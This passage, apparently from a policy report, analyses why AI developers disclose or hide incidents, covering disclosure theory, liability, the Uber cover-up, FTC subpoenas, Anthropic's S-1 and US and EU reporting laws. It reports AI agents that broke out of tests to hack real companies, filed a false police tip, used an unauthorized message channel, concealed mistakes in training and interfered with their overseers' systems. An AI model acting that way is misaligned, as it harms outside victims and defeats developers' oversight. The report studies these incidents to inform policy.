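Verification is a harder problem. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim. "Our agents broke into three companies" is closer to a claim about a diamond's weight, because the victims can confirm it. But only the company holds the records needed to check "we searched and found nothing else." In Grossman's market, the sellers with the best goods can prove their quality most easily. A developer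 with an excellent record can't prove it in the same way, so the process that should expose its worse rivals may never start.

Grossman proposed warranties for goods whose quality is hard to check. A buyer can't easily judge how well a factory built a car but will notice if it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of a promise about quality. Buyers would take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller had something to hide. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate anyone its agents harm, but victims of a quiet break-in by an agent may not notice it and so would not claim compensation.

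Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who could absorb only a few. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. A system card could turn out the same way if the company chooses which tests to put in the summary. A sensible reader would then assume that no omitted test went better than the weakest one in the summary.

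Comparing companies is no easier. Buyers in Grossman's model all agree about which box is better, but AI findings come in different units, with no settled way to count them. Anthropic's July report gave the numbers of incidents and runs, which work out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. Nobody can calculate a similar rate from OpenAI's six September cases. If outsiders can't tell which record is better, a developer gains little by publishing a good one, and its rivals lose little by publishing nothing.

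Skepticism puts pressure on a developer to disclose only if the audience acts on it. In the theories, buyers pay less when they suspect bad news. But a customer who depends on a developer's product may suspect the worst and renew the contract anyway, and people harmed by agents may not be customers. The Philadelphia police could not have penalized Anthropic for its silence about the false murder tip, because they did not know it had anything to disclose.

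### What would make silence informative

Dye's theory depends on outsiders' doubt about whether a silent company has anything to report. Mandatory tests would remove much of that doubt if every developer had to run the same tests before using a model internally and outsiders knew when the tests finished. A required format would also make the results comparable. The rule could have an effect without forcing companies to publish their results, since developers with good results would want to show them.

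An outside evaluator could reduce concealment without revealing any findings. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied investors who have some chance of discovering whether a firm has received information. As that chance increases, the firm lowers the cutoff below which it withholds news. An evaluator could give outsiders the same kind of knowledge by announcing only that a developer had finished reviewing its agents' logs. The evaluator would need enough access to confirm that the review took place and covered the right records.

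A public duty to monitor would serve the same purpose for incidents as mandatory tests do for findings. The law could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do, search them at fixed intervals and announce when each search is complete. Without such a duty, companies decide for themselves how hard to look and can choose not to know, and liability law may strengthen their incentive to do so. The duty would have to be demanding, because in the worked example a company with a 90% chance of knowing still hides nearly a quarter of what it might find.

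Mandatory disclosure can close the remaining gap only if companies comply. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the penalty for getting caught against the benefit of silence. A developer therefore has little to fear from even a large fine if it can keep an incident out of all outside records.

The theories suggest that mandatory reporting is most useful for the worst findings. Companies will often publish good or middling news once outsiders know that they have looked for problems, so the findings that stay hidden are the worst ones. California and the European Union require reports of only the most serious cases, which companies are least likely to disclose voluntarily. How well these laws work therefore depends largely on whether their legal definitions of a serious case cover the findings that companies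 most want to hide.

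## How legal liability rewards or punishes disclosure

The theories above include lawsuits and official investigations among the drawbacks of disclosure. The law also penalizes concealment, so a company choosing between the two has to guess how likely it is to get caught.

### What a disclosure sets off

When a developer announces an incident, it tells people that they may have a claim. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had not noticed the break-ins, so until then they had no reason to consult a lawyer. Notifying victims early does have a small legal benefit for the company, because in many US states the deadline for suing runs from the day victims learned of the injury or should have, so their claims expire sooner.

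US courts let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, so an announcement can also become evidence. If a company admits that "our agents reached a real database," plaintiffs don't have to prove whose agents they were. The admission also shows that the company knew of the danger by a certain date. Even an alarming finding that has harmed nobody can therefore carry a legal risk, because if the same behavior later injures someone, the plaintiff can argue that the developer had a warning.

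Federal evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. Most courts do not extend that protection to a company's written investigation of what went wrong. Anthropic could therefore cut live web access for its internal tests with little legal risk, but its explanation of why it did so gave plaintiffs a statement they could quote.

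Disclosure can also reduce a developer's liability. If a developer quickly warns the owner of a hacked system, the owner can limit the damage for which the developer might have to pay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. This research only partly supports publishing incidents, because an incident report shows that a company's precautions failed, whereas governance records show that it took them.

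### When hiding is cheaper

A company caught hiding an incident is still liable for it, and usually pays more than if it had disclosed it. Juries can add punitive damages when a company knowingly disregarded other people's safety, and a cover-up is good evidence that it knew. Judges may extend the deadline for suing if the company hid the injury. Lying to customers or investors can be fraud, and misleading investigators or destroying records can be obstruction. The company also loses the chance to argue that it acted in good faith, an argument that often persuades prosecutors and regulators to be lenient.

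Call the cost of disclosing D, the extra penalty for hiding P and the chance of exposure q. A company that discloses pays D. A company that hides pays D + P if someone finds out and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is q(D + P). Hiding is cheaper when

q(D + P) < D

Hiding and disclosing cost the same on average when the chance of exposure is D ÷ (D + P), where D is the cost of disclosing and P is the extra penalty for concealment. If disclosing costs $20 million and the extra penalty is $60 million, the break-even chance is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. With a 10% chance of exposure, hiding costs $8 million on average, much less than disclosing. With a 40% chance, it costs $32 million, which is more than disclosing.

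| Extra penalty for hiding, compared with the cost of disclosing | Chance of exposure above which disclosing is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | Never cheaper |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Punitive damages alone rarely reach the amounts in the bottom rows of the table. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a developer's only cost of disclosure is compensating victims, punitive damages will therefore seldom deter it from hiding an incident that has less than a 10% chance of coming out. Failures recorded only in the company's own logs may well be that unlikely to come out, and raising the chance of discovery (q) would do more to deter hiding them than raising the penalty (P).

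The chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the incident. With five people, q is about 23%, and hiding is cheaper in the $20 million example. A sixth person raises q to about 26%, which makes disclosure cheaper. Real leaks are not independent, since one resignation can encourage another, but a company that wants to hide something still has a reason to tell few of its staff.

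The test ignores timing, which often favors delay. A company about to raise money may prefer a large cost next year to a smaller one this month. The test also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the executive who decides may have left before the penalty comes.

### Uber's hidden breach

In November 2016, two hackers told the ride-hailing company Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 US driver's license numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before he learned of the new breach.

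Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In August 2017, the FTC announced a settlement over the earlier breach without knowing about the later one. Uber kept the later breach secret for about a year, until a new chief executive had it investigated and the company disclosed it. When Uber made the payment, it would have been hard to factor a change of leadership within months into any estimate of q.

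Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over its concealment of a 2016 data breach. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, its former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting its role and cooperating, and prosecutors credited its new managers' prompt disclosure of the breach.

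Sullivan's conviction shows that an executive can get a criminal record for hiding an incident. But the jury convicted him for obstructing an open federal investigation and concealing a felony committed by human hackers, not simply for failing to tell Uber's customers. If an AI agent breaks into a system and no person intended it, there may be no felony to conceal, and prosecutors would have to rely on obstruction or fraud.

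### The FTC probe

OpenAI and Anthropic are now in a position more like Uber's. The FTC subpoenaed both in mid-October 2026 for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Before the subpoenas, keeping quiet about a break-in would usually have been lawful unless a specific reporting duty applied. Withholding a record the subpoenas cover could now be a crime, so the likely penalty for hiding an incident has risen, even though the FTC has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

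The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the subpoenas run to more than 50 pages each and also demand marketing materials. These materials help the agency show deception, because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote at the time. A developer that advertises its safety therefore takes more legal risk by hiding a failure than one that makes no such claims.

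*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that this disclosure did not prompt it. The companies' disclosures probably helped the agency decide what to ask for, but other complaints about AI products were also attracting attention. Around the same time, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in a case about young users and mental health, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

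The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It typically obtains a binding order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. An investigation initially burdens a company more through legal fees, executives' time and the documents it uncovers, which other plaintiffs may later obtain.

### Who is liable when nobody gave the order

AI systems are not legal persons, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. US hacking law mainly punishes intentional access, and intent is hard to show if an agent chose its own target. Negligence doesn't require intent, but a plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable.

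FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according to The News International. That rule would cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had told its models to attempt complex attacks. It would not obviously cover Anthropic's false police tip, which came from an agent inventing example tasks. Ferguson's remark is only a view about what the law should do, and no court has ruled on it.

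Responsibility is clearer in these cases than it will be when customers run the agents, because the developer both built the agent and put it to work. In the tests run by the security firm Irregular, the developer and the contractor could still argue over who left the connection open. Anthropic accepted part of the blame in July, but its October filing to sell shares attributes the configuration error to the testing partner, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. If the article's summary is accurate, Anthropic told investors less about its share of the fault than it had told the public.

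Earlier cases offer limited guidance. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a Canadian tribunal's decision to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. That claim came from a customer of the company using the chatbot, which differs from a claim by a stranger whose server an AI agent has broken into. US courts typically treat software as a service, so it isn't subject to strict liability for defective products. Makers of self-driving systems avoided liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

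Each disclosure weakens the defense of the next developer to be sued. In July 2026 a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected a test agent to attack a real company, but that argument would be much weaker after four developers had admitted to such incidents. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts may find an entire industry's habits unreasonable. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver on board, although receivers were not yet standard, because one cost little compared with the lost cargo. Anthropic found its first break-ins quickly once it searched, so a court could ask another developer why it had never looked.

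Haykel also discusses two ways to change the incentives. Lawmakers could grant developers immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, which would cut D and make openness less costly even when exposure is unlikely. But victims might lose their compensation. A no-fault fund would pay victims without proof of blame. It would also encourage people to report suspicious events, so it could raise q as well as lower D.

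### Why a company may prefer not to know

The expected-cost test starts after a company has found something. Liability can also discourage it from looking.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares strict liability with negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has an incentive to learn about risks in time to reduce them. Under negligence, it pays only if it fell short of a standard of care. It may then benefit from not investigating if courts judge it by what it actually knew, but ignorance is no defense if they judge it by what it should have found out.

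US product law generally expects manufacturers to test their goods and to know what an expert in the field would know, so ignorance is a poor defense against ordinary damages. It is a better defense against punitive damages, which usually require proof that the company was aware of the danger.

A duty to publish can also reduce research. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) found that companies gather more information when they are allowed to keep bad results secret.

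Suppose a product is worth $60 to buyers who know it is safe and $40 to buyers who know it is risky, and both cases are equally likely. Half of the companies can research the risk, but buyers can't tell which ones. If disclosure is voluntary, companies with good results publish them and sell at $60. Two-thirds of the silent companies did no research, and their products are worth $50 on average. The other third are hiding a $40 product, so buyers pay silent companies about $46.67. A company that does the research can expect to sell at $53.33 on average, $6.67 more than it would get without the research.

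A law that forces companies to publish whatever they find can discourage research. Suppose buyers would pay $60 for a product if research produced good results and $40 if it produced bad ones, and both are equally likely. Under this law, buyers know that a silent company has done no research, so they pay $50. A company that does the research also gets $50 on average, so even a small research cost would deter it. This example leaves out the chance to fix a risk once it is found, which may be the main reason to do research on AI.

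Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem under negligence but not under strict liability, because a company that pays for all the harm gains nothing by concealing the risk. This favors strict liability for AI agents, but only if victims can find out who harmed them. Requiring companies to research the risks would also help, even when victims can't identify who harmed them.

Meta's handling of research on its social networks is a partial test of how liability affects disclosure. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, the company ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project instead of publishing the result or studying it further. One employee worried that the company would look like tobacco firms that knew cigarettes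 were harmful and didn't disclose it.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, since people who know they have quit Facebook may report what they think researchers expect. But in a larger experiment published the same year, people who left Facebook for four weeks also felt somewhat better. A flawed method is usually a reason to design a better study. The filings come from school districts that are suing Meta, and the districts selected the messages that helped their case.

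In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young user and awarded her $6 million. Both juries saw internal Meta documents, but nobody can say how much any one document influenced the verdicts, which Meta disputed. Meta still had to explain research it had stopped, because the early results and the employees' messages remained.

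Other companies could conclude from this that a study should be done properly or not begun at all. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had considered the second possibility in a 2021 email later released in the New Mexico case. He asked whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues, and remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things and drew less criticism.

AI developers can't avoid research so easily, because they must test a model to improve it, but they can still choose narrow questions. OpenAI, for example, limited its outside investigators to the week of the Hugging Face attack, which made a quick report possible but kept the earlier warning signs out of it.

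### Lawyers and the written record

In court, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared because it expects a lawsuit. Neither covers the facts themselves, so a developer can't make its agents' logs secret by sending them to a lawyer, though it may be able to withhold the lawyer's analysis of them.

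When there are hundreds of millions of transcripts, a plaintiff who wins access to them still has to find the incident, while the company's lawyers may have a memo describing it.

Companies want this protection to cover technical reports as well, so lawyers often hire the investigators. But in 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Companies can try to avoid that outcome by asking for an oral briefing or a report with little analysis, but engineers then have less written material to learn from.

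Insurers can also discourage disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers insurers supply after a cyberattack sometimes don't want information about the victim's safeguards recorded or shared, for fear that plaintiffs will use it. As a result, insurers often don't know which safeguards were in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that greater liability for AI companies could similarly lead insurers to help clients limit lawsuits without making their systems much safer. This forecast is based on cybersecurity, but companies there also had hard-to-see failures and few reporting duties.

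Attorney-client privilege can encourage disclosure, because staff may be franker with a lawyer than in a document that a jury might see, and a company that gets honest advice may decide to disclose. Privilege does not protect legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, applied that exception to Meta, ruling that the company could not withhold certain documents after finding that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings that could create liability.

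Sharing a privileged report with an outsider usually ends the privilege. A developer therefore has a legal reason to give raw transcripts to a third-party evaluator such as METR but withhold its own explanation of them.

Prosecutors may give developers a reason to document and report incidents. The Justice Department announced a task force on November 5, 2026, to coordinate its AI cases. The National Law Review reports that the task force will write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, and advises developers to improve their procedures for documenting and escalating incidents. If the guidance gives credit for reporting an incident early, a written record could help a developer in a criminal case even though it would hurt the developer in a civil one.

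### What investors are entitled to hear

Publicly traded companies have broader disclosure duties, but many AI incidents fall outside them. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has applied a rule on reporting material cybersecurity incidents. It covers only events that endanger a company's own systems or the information in them, so an agent breaking into someone else's server doesn't clearly qualify. Google's parent company could also have judged the three break-ins by Gemini too small to matter to its investors.

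Apart from specific disclosure duties like this one, US securities law mostly punishes misleading statements. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths but not over pure silence. Penalties for half-truths can be modest. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew it had suffered them.

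The rules are much stricter for a company selling shares for the first time. It must file a registration statement, and if that document omits an important fact it was legally required to include, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Hiding an incident from the statement therefore carries a high P, and q is also high because plaintiffs' lawyers go through the document if the share price falls.

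Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) under those rules on October 26. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's filing covers the company's four break-ins and gives the length of the sessions, roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and read an individual's personal data.

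NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had published all four by September 9. The filing reveals more about continuing weaknesses. According to International Business Times UK, Anthropic admits that its monitoring does not cover every internal or external deployment and that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* adds that the company may notice a sharp acceleration in its models' development only after it has happened.

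Anthropic also describes some misuse as having already happened. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company cites a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude in attempted break-ins at about 30 targets in September 2025. Anthropic has a good legal reason to do this, because in 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for warning only that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so.

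The SEC's staff may have prompted some of the detail. In a June 1 notice, Anthropic (2026) said that it had confidentially submitted a draft, almost two months before it found the first break-ins. The public version devotes more pages to risk than a confidential version seen by Reuters. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* says that the staff may ask a company to expand its risk discussion, but that changes can also reflect management's own choices or new events. The break-ins were one such event.

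The legal threat encourages companies to list many risks more than to show which matter most, since they are rarely sued for warning investors too much. Anthropic lists extinction alongside the possible loss of key staff. It also says it may be unable to insure itself adequately, because even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This warning helps shareholders see that the company might bear the cost of such a disaster itself, but it gives potential victims little idea of how likely the disaster is.

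thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misaligned behavior mostly as an ordinary business problem. Some of this probably comes with the form, which asks what could hurt the investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Under the present rules, a developer has to tell investors about harm to outsiders only when that harm could also matter to the business.

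## What reporting laws compel, and what they leave to the company

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report some AI incidents to officials, whether or not the incidents matter to investors. No US federal law clearly does the same. According to Fischer and Presta, the state laws' reporting threshold is so high that no AI break-in disclosed so far has clearly met it.

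In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or mass damage | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation | Covered if the event fits the definition |
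| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (both from 2027) | The same incidents | 72 hours | A state office | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Covered if the event fits the definition |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious property damage | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Disputed |
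| EU code of practice | The same incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | None of its own | Disputed |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta did not sign. It must still obey Article 55, but it has not promised to meet any deadline more exact than "without undue delay".

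In a short report to California, the developer gives the date, describes the event, explains why it qualifies and states whether it involved internal use of a model. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, so they inform officials but not the public. Developers don't have to tell the victim either. Even if the Hugging Face attack had clearly met the definition, OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 without contacting Hugging Face.

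### The Hugging Face attack under the state laws

All three states define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face attack and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The categories are:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or is injured. Nobody took OpenAI's weights.
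- **Catastrophe.** A single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack did nothing close to this.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its agents, but they injured nobody.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

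Only the deception category could apply, and only if the incident meets every part of its definition. The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI has since described an unauthorized message channel, but this is weak evidence of deception because one of OpenAI's teams saw the channel in May.

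The condition about the test is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the exercise to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest part is showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and this attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries. An argument on the other side is that SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the kinds of AI conduct that could lead to catastrophe. California officials nevertheless said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

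Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes reporting depend on findings that should come after it. A developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, and officials want reports so that they can find out. Laws that require reports only after mass harm also give officials little new information, since they would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway.

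OpenAI's finding that models tried to conceal their mistakes during training may fit the deception category better than a break-in does. But to report it in California, OpenAI would have to state in writing that its model had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and few lawyers would advise a client to volunteer that in a doubtful case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the EU

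On July 31, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each privately told the Commission about their break-ins before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to fine them on August 2. The prospect of fines may have encouraged them to speak, but both were about to publish anyway, so they had little to lose by telling the Commission early.

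It is unclear whether Article 55 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody and did not seriously damage property or critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI's promise under the code of practice is a better basis for a duty to report, since the code expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

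On August 29, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act. One group covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. On October 14, Euronews reported that the Commission had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts insufficient and had demanded more from both.

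Press accounts differ on how far the case has gone, but they are compatible, since regulators usually request documents before deciding whether to bring a case. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed an inquiry. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German summary of the Euronews report, mentions only requests for information and says the Commission has not found a violation.

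Even if a developer's original duty to report was doubtful, the Commission can fine it for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can also run its own evaluation of the model. OpenAI may have been free to keep quiet about the attack in July, but it now risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office about it.

The companies could still argue that the Act doesn't apply. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the break-ins. A Commission official replied that the rules apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under that interpretation, a developer would not have to report an escape that its engineers stopped in time, or a break-in that had no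 effect in Europe.

### Federal demands without a federal law

On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the process. None of these promises obliges a company to tell a victim or regulator about an incident. The Accord is voluntary, and PYMNTS reports that it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

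Ten days later, just after Anthropic told the State Department about its model's 20 visa applications, a White House task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced on October 4, described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

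The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, in which the group is to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the system developers will use to report incidents.

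A White House task force can't fine a company on its own authority, but its members have other ways to apply pressure. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, also chairs the FTC, which subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that same month. A developer that ignores the task force may therefore face a separate investigation by a member's agency, even if it has broken no reporting law.

Federal agencies define incidents much more broadly than the states do. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's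 restrictions or oversight. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider provoked it by feeding the agent malicious instructions.

The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like control incidents too. The agencies also invite reports of near misses and ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyze root causes. The federal government has published a definition that fits the incidents of 2026 but has not required anyone to use it. The states' binding laws use a definition that mostly doesn't cover those incidents.

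In November, the task force turned to legal protection, and press accounts differ on whom it meant to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said the task force had advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer. The summary presents this as a way to get AI companies to report. CNA, drawing on an official statement about the same November 12 meeting, says the task force discussed reporting standards for AI developers and, separately, how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

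The task force's wording supports the narrower account. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes it as saying that the risks have changed for organizations that had "reasonable protections in place" a short time ago. This describes victims of AI attacks, so an AI developer would probably benefit only if it were hacked itself. The advice also does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

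Protecting victims from punishment could make developers more open. A bank that doesn't expect to be punished for its weak defenses is more likely to report a break-in by an AI agent. Investigators may then trace the agent to its developer, which would give developers more reason to come forward first.

Congress has not passed a reporting law. The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill, would require internal risk management and third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that incoming members were still considering how to respond to AI-driven cyberattacks in early December.

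### How a reporting duty changes the company's choice

A reporting duty makes hiding an incident more expensive, but the state fines are too small to matter much. If disclosing an incident costs a company $20 million and getting caught hiding it costs $80 million, hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 25%. California's $1 million fine lowers that threshold only to 24.7%.

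The EU's fine is far larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe 3% of it, or $600 million, which would lower the break-even chance to about 3%. But if the company sees a 10% chance that the Commission will impose the maximum, the average fine is $60 million and the break-even chance is about 14%. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year of enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

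Confidentiality can encourage reporting more than a small fine does. Suppose a private report to officials would cost the company $5 million. If the incident later became public anyway, the company would pay the other $15 million but avoid the penalty for hiding it. With California's fine included, reporting would be cheaper than hiding the incident whenever the chance of exposure was above about 8%. This calculation assumes that officials keep the report private and don't start a costly investigation.

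| Situation | Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 25% |
| $1 million fine | 24.7% |
| $600 million fine, with a 10% chance that regulators impose it | 14% |
| $1 million fine and a confidential report | 8% |
| $600 million fine, certain if the incident comes out | 3% |

A reporting law doesn't apply to an event below its threshold, so the company can stay silent about the event and later tell critics that it reported everything the law required. The company is also the first to decide whether an event meets the threshold, and officials can't dispute its reading of a term like "deception" if they have never heard of the event.

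Deadlines limit how long a company can keep checking before it reports an incident. If California's limit had applied to OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal, the company would have missed it by about two weeks. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police after nine days, which would have met a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one.

Short deadlines make reports less accurate, because a complicated failure usually takes more than three days to understand. Signatories of the EU code therefore promise a brief first report, updates while the problem lasts and a final report once they have resolved it. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for cases where a full report would distract engineers from stopping the harm.

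California's 15-day reporting deadline, however, starts only when a developer discovers the incident, so a careless developer gets more time than a careful one. For Anthropic's April break-in, the 15 days would not have begun until the company searched its records in July.

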